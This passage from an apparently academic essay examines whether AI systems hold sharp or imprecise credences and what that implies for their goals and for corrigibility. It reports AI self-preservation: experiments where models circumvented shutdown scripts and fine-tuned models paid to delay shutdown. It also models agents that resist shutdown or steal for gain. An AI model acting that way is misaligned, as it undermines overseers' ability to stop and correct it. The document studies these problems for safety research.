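The intervals helped distinguish, to some extent, between questions with several good answers and questions the models knew too little about. In one task, the model had to work out a rule for changing words, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Yang and colleagues made the right answer more ambiguous by randomly turning some letters into lower case. More ambiguity increased the uncertainty in the model's single probabilities but left the measure of imprecision about the same. As the model saw more examples,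 the imprecision fell along with its errors.

A model that will write an exact number when asked will also write an interval when asked, so writing an interval is not evidence that its belief is imprecise. A sharp probability function can also encode how much evidence supports a probability, and a model could use that information to choose the interval's width.

Yang and colleagues separately asked for the most a model would pay for a $1 ticket on each answer, but required these prices to add up to $1. This requirement rules out totals below $1, which could reveal imprecision. For example, the agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] for toothpaste would pay at most 30 cents in total for a ticket on toothpaste and a ticket against it.

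### A test for imprecision

A better test would not fix the ticket prices in advance, and it would compare an event of unknown probability with one of known probability. The tester could find the most a model will pay for each ticket by making a series of offers that it can accept or decline. The table shows what three agents would pay for four tickets, each of which pays $1 if it wins. Two are on and against H, the proposition that the next object out of the stranger's bag is toothpaste, and two are on heads and tails of a fair coin.

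| Agent | Total for H and not-H | Total for heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.45 in H | $0.45 + $0.55 = $1 | $0.50 + $0.50 = $1 |
| Sharp credence of 0.45 in H, dislikes risk | Less than $1 | Less than $1 |
| Interval [0.1, 0.8] for H, follows maximin | $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30 | $0.50 + $0.50 = $1 |

The coin distinguishes imprecision from a general dislike of risk. It also partly guards against the negation errors that Li and colleagues found, because a model that simply mishandles the word "not" should have trouble with both events.

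Using only purchases also avoids a pricing habit that could be mistaken for imprecise beliefs. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a language model might have learned this habit from human writing. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) explains the gap through differences between buying and selling, without appealing to imprecise beliefs. Since buying a ticket against H amounts to selling one on H, the tester can learn the model's selling price without asking it to sell anything.

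The price test works best for agents with a cautious rule such as maximin. Under a permissive rule, an agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] may accept or refuse a ticket on H at any price between 10 and 80 cents, so it need not have a definite buying price. A small bonus could reveal this kind of imprecision. Suppose the model can choose between a $1 ticket on H and 45 cents. Adding a cent to either option should settle the choice for an agent with a sharp credence of 0.45, but the imprecise agent may still choose either, because the extra cent does not close its preferential gap.

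Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, which complicates this test, because an extra cent would also have little effect on a sharp agent that made random errors or whose credence varied from run to run. The tester could use Smolin and Wilder's method of asking many questions after the same piece of reasoning. If the model switched clearly at some price after each piece of reasoning, even at a different price each time, it would be acting on one number per run. If its choices stayed unsettled over a wide range of prices for H, but not for events with known chances, imprecision would be the more likely explanation. No test of choices could detect imprecision in a model that always acted on one function from its credal set.

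Giving a model the option of saying that it can't decide is unlikely to reveal where it lacks a definite ranking. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some bundles of goods unranked. When asked to compare those bundles, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. A definite answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that it has a definite ranking.

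No published study appears to have used two-sided prices or small bonuses to test whether a language model's credences are imprecise. The closest experiment gave models a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance and a gamble on an urn with unknown contents. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers, which included Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, chose the known chance almost every time, far more often than people usually do. But an agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 in both gambles could also choose the known one every time, just to break the tie. Offering slightly more money for the urn would show whether the models were only breaking ties.

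Even a strong preference for known chances may not come from an imprecise belief. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment closely resembling Ellsberg's with human participants. The participants made much the same choices as in his experiments, but in the new setting none of the classic theories of aversion to unknown chances could explain them. A language model might also make such choices because its training data may contain many descriptions of people making them.

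Economists have a more thorough method. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's choices fit the full set of axioms behind expected utility, both when the probabilities were known and when they were not. People were about as consistent with expected utility in both conditions, though there was more scope for rival theories to explain their choices when the probabilities were unknown, and individuals differed considerably. Researchers could usefully run the same comparison on language models, especially with newly invented situations that the models could not have read about. It would also help to test newer models, because the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's experiment came from the GPT-5.6 series and developers have since released more capable systems.

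## What sharp or imprecise beliefs would imply about an AI system's goals

Forecasts that AI systems will have coherent beliefs usually come with forecasts about their goals. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that authors who expect advanced systems to maximize expected utility typically also suggest that these systems will gather resources and resist being shut down. Representation theorems connect beliefs to goals by deriving a probability function and a utility function together from an agent's preferences.

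### Deriving beliefs and goals from choices

In the best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, so a $10 bet on rain is the act that gives $10 in rainy states and nothing in dry ones. Savage assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive. He also assumes, among other conditions, that an agent that would rather bet on rain than on heads for a $10 prize would choose the same way for any other prize.

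We can infer an agent's credences from its choices between bets with the same prize. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin ten times, which gives 1,024 equally probable sequences. Let H again be the proposition that the next object out of the stranger's bag is toothpaste. If the agent would rather bet on H than on any 460 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 461 of them than on H, its credence in H is between 0.449 and 0.451. More tosses would narrow the range. We can then use the agent's credences to infer its utilities from its choices between gambles. For example, if it is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, its utility for $40 is halfway between its utilities for $100 and nothing.

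The procedure works only if the agent's preferences are complete. An agent whose credence in H is the interval [0.1, 0.8] has no preference between betting on H and betting on any number of sequences from 103 to 819, so its choices never determine a single credence in H.

*Context-dependent Utilities* states Savage's result that preferences meeting his conditions determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a linear transformation (the choice of zero point and unit). *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probabilities are unique only given the utility function, and that this uniqueness rests on a convention that no choice could refute, namely that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's result therefore seems to let an observer infer a system's beliefs and goals from its choices only if the observer adopts that convention.

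The same choices can fit different beliefs when the value of money depends on the outcome. For example, a forecaster and a commuter might accept the same bet on rain even though the commuter thinks rain is less likely, because the commuter needs money more on wet days to pay for taxis.

| | Credence in rain | Value of $1 if it rains | Value of $1 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
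| Commuter | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |

If a bet pays x dollars when it rains and y dollars when it doesn't, the forecaster values it at 0.5x + 0.5y, and the commuter values it at 0.2 × 4x + 0.8y = 0.8x + 0.8y. The second figure is always 1.6 times the first, so the two rank all such bets identically. If both then see a dark cloud that is three times as likely to appear before rain as before dry weather, the forecaster's credence in rain rises to 0.75 and the commuter's to about 0.43, but they still rank the bets identically.

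Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms for preferences in which utility depends on events and the probabilities are not unique. This matters for AI systems because the same behavior can reflect either beliefs or values. A system that spends little on preventing an accident may think the accident is improbable, or may not mind it much. The ambiguity also affects the price test for imprecision, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the model whether or not H is true.

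### Coherent behaviour without a goal

Even a system whose choices fit expected utility theory perfectly may have no goals in the ordinary sense. Shah argues for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action a for every possible history h, and define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise.

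The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so it maximizes U. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. The robot maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching, and there is no particular way to exploit the robot, but it is hard to describe it as wanting anything.

The construction works whatever the robot believes. Shah imagines that part of such an agent could predict the world very accurately without the predictions ever affecting what the agent does. A twitching robot could therefore have a sharp, coherent credence in every proposition and still pursue nothing, so sharp credences do not imply goals.

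Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent. The natural reply to the argument is that some utility functions are much more probable than others. U is in general as complicated as the policy it describes, while a function that counts paperclips is short. Shah accepts that an agent that maximizes an explicitly stored utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. The incentives that AI Impacts describes also favor simple utility functions over outcomes. An agent that wastes money on taxis because of its circular preferences about cities could fix the problem by ranking the cities consistently, which leaves it with preferences about outcomes. Such functions are therefore more likely because of how people build and improve AI systems, not because of the representation theorems.

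### From imprecise credences to incomplete preferences

An agent can have an exact goal and still lack complete preferences. Suppose a medical system values only the number of patients cured, and assigns the probability interval [0.1, 0.8] to the hypothesis that a new drug works. The new drug will cure 100 patients if it works and none if it doesn't, so its expected number of cures ranges from 10 to 80. An older drug will certainly cure 45. The system has a preferential gap between the two drugs, and the gap would remain even if a better dose of the older drug cured 46.

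Gaps like this can also come from values alone. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. This person may know exactly how each flavour tastes. A 2017 theorem by Richard Bradley (not the author of the urn counterexample) allows for both sources. It represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function, and the pairs may differ in either function.

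The two sources can even produce identical choices. Compare the agent that has the interval [0.1, 0.8] for H and values every dollar equally with an agent that has a sharp credence of 0.5 in H but no settled view of how valuable a dollar would be if H were true. The second agent's utility functions value that dollar at anywhere from one ninth to four times as much as a dollar if H is false. Both agents prefer the same bets on H and leave the same bets unranked, so an agent's failure to rank two bets does not show that its beliefs are imprecise. A failure to rank outcomes that involve no uncertainty, such as the ice creams, has to come from the agent's values. But a tester who found no such failures could not conclude that the agent's beliefs were imprecise, because the second agent has a sharp credence and still ranks all sure sums of money once it knows whether H is true.

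Common training methods also hide gaps in human preferences. Developers often have people pick the better of two answers, then train a reward model to predict their picks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people asked to choose this way cannot say that the two answers are incomparable. They prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational in the data, since that person may choose differently the next time.

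### Using gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown

Thornley wants to put preferential gaps into AI systems as a safety measure. The shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, do not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Thornley suggest that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about the button. If such an agent is indifferent between shutting down early and shutting down later, any improvement to the later option will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown.

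Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths even if one of them is improved by any amount. Imprecise credences would not produce this pattern, since the medical system would choose the older drug if it cured more than 80 patients. Thornley does not rely on them either. He expects competent agents to update ordinary probabilities by conditionalization, and cites Dutch book and accuracy arguments for this.

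One might worry that such an agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options gives some probability to every length of life. Its preferences can then settle the choice. He proves that under some further conditions the agent will be neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost to make one length more probable than another. In his example, an agent that has learned to want only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it:

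| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible length of its life, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, and allows it. It knows that resisting would probably work, but it gives no weight to the resulting change in probabilities. Given a few more conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its choices affect the length of its life. Its preferences over the options it actually meets are then complete, so an observer watching it work would see no gaps in them.

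### Petersen's rule for avoiding dominated plans

If gaps made an agent choose badly, the agent or its developers would have a reason to remove them, so the proposal would be fragile. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps do make agents play dominated strategies. Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent picks any of the plans that are acceptable to it now, except those that another such plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that combines the rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. To simplify the proofs, Petersen gives the agent precise beliefs, so all the gaps come from its values.

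A second worry, called trammelling, is that repeated choices will gradually make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Charlie Steiner suggested this about Thornley's policy. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have picked the water. Petersen proves that, for agents that do not know what choices are coming, trammelling occurs only if new options appear, and that even then it is limited by the number of mutually incomparable options.

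A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the first step, when the agent commits to a plan. The objection is fair as applied to shutdown, because an agent could avoid every dominated plan and still commit at the outset to one that includes disabling the button. Petersen's result shows that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead it to choose dominated plans, but safety also requires something like Thornley's neutrality.

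### Objections to the shutdown proposal

A drawback of making an agent neutral about the length of its life is that it ignores how its choices affect that length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers an agent that collects coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game. The training aims for an agent that presses the button half the time, however many more coins a longer game would offer. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that one should not pay taxes because one will be richer for not paying, whether or not one goes to jail. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

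Thornley concedes that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent that wants to enrich its user can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will make another $100, but stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The expected total is $100 if it earns the money legally and $3 if it steals. A neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will not resist shutdown, so developers can stop it and retrain it to care about the law.

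Another problem arises when the agent can commit itself in advance. In one of Thornley's cases, the agent can build a robot that will prevent early shutdown only if the agent gets good news about its future earnings. With the robot, average earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.33 when shutdown comes late and stay at $2 when it comes early, so a neutral agent builds it. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, since building the robot would normally use resources.

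Thornley's derivation uses a principle called Negative Dominance. Lederman (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with the standard Independence axiom when preferences are incomplete. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of them the agent prefers. Thornley accepts that neutral agents violate Independence. This violation exposes them to a different kind of money pump and might give them a reason to change their preferences.

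Thorstad also doubts that the problem calls for a solution with such serious drawbacks. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares about interfering with the shutdown button only because of the consequences. An agent that cared about human wishes might also object to the interference itself once someone had asked it to shut down, and it might take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad finds the experimental evidence of resistance to shutdown limited. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented a shutdown script 88–95% of the time to finish a list of problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

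Benavoli and colleagues propose a different design, in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over the rest of the task, so no gain on the task can justify disobeying. An ordinary real-valued utility function cannot express this priority. An agent with this priority could still rank all its options and have sharp credences, so preferential gaps are not the only way to build an agent that accepts shutdown.

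### Tests on trained agents

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in grid games with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). In October 2026 they reran those experiments with larger models because the order of the options had partly caused the earlier results.

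The training prompts let a model choose both when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. After training, the models varied their choice of shutdown time, even though later shutdown usually allowed higher-scoring work. For a given time, they almost never chose the worse work. One would expect this pattern from a preferential gap. If the models had been indifferent between shutdown times, they would have chosen the one that allowed the higher score, and if they had been choosing randomly in general, they would have chosen bad work more often.

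The harder test was whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown with work scoring 3 and a 35% chance of late shutdown with work scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, while the score at each shutdown time falls by 2, so a neutral agent would never write the script. The table gives the share of answers in which the models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

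| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gains | New reward, small gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the direction Thornley predicted, even though the test was a different kind of task from the training prompts. But all four models still paid in most cases on the main test, so none was close to neutral. The models had between 8 and 20 billion parameters and were answering hypothetical questions, so the results are weak evidence about how a capable agent with real means of resisting would behave. The prompts stated all the probabilities, so any gaps the training produced came from the models' values and not from imprecise beliefs.

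### Which forecasts need sharp credences

The forecast is that one probability function and one utility function will account for everything a system does. This requires the system to have sharp credences, or at least to behave as if it did. It also requires complete values, so a system with sharp credences but incomplete values, like the ice cream buyer's, would not fit the forecast.

A forecast that an AI system will resist shutdown can hold even if the system's beliefs are imprecise. Suppose a system wants paperclips, can spend one paperclip on resisting shutdown, and assigns the interval [0.1, 0.8] to the proposition that resisting would succeed. If success would bring 5 more paperclips, the expected net gain runs from −0.5 to 3, and the system has no preference. If success would bring 100, the gain runs from 9 to 79, so the system prefers to resist on every probability function in its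 credal set. Imprecision makes a difference only when the benefit of success is small compared with the cost of resisting.

The forecast does need an assumption about goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off all other options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such policies would also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that a system may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that staying in operation may not serve all of them together.

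Sharpness matters most in close decisions. In the case with 5 paperclips at stake, a system with a sharp credence above 0.2 resists shutdown. A system with the interval allows shutdown if it follows maximin, and may allow or resist it if its decision rule is permissive. To predict such a choice, an observer would need to know the system's decision rule as well as its credences.
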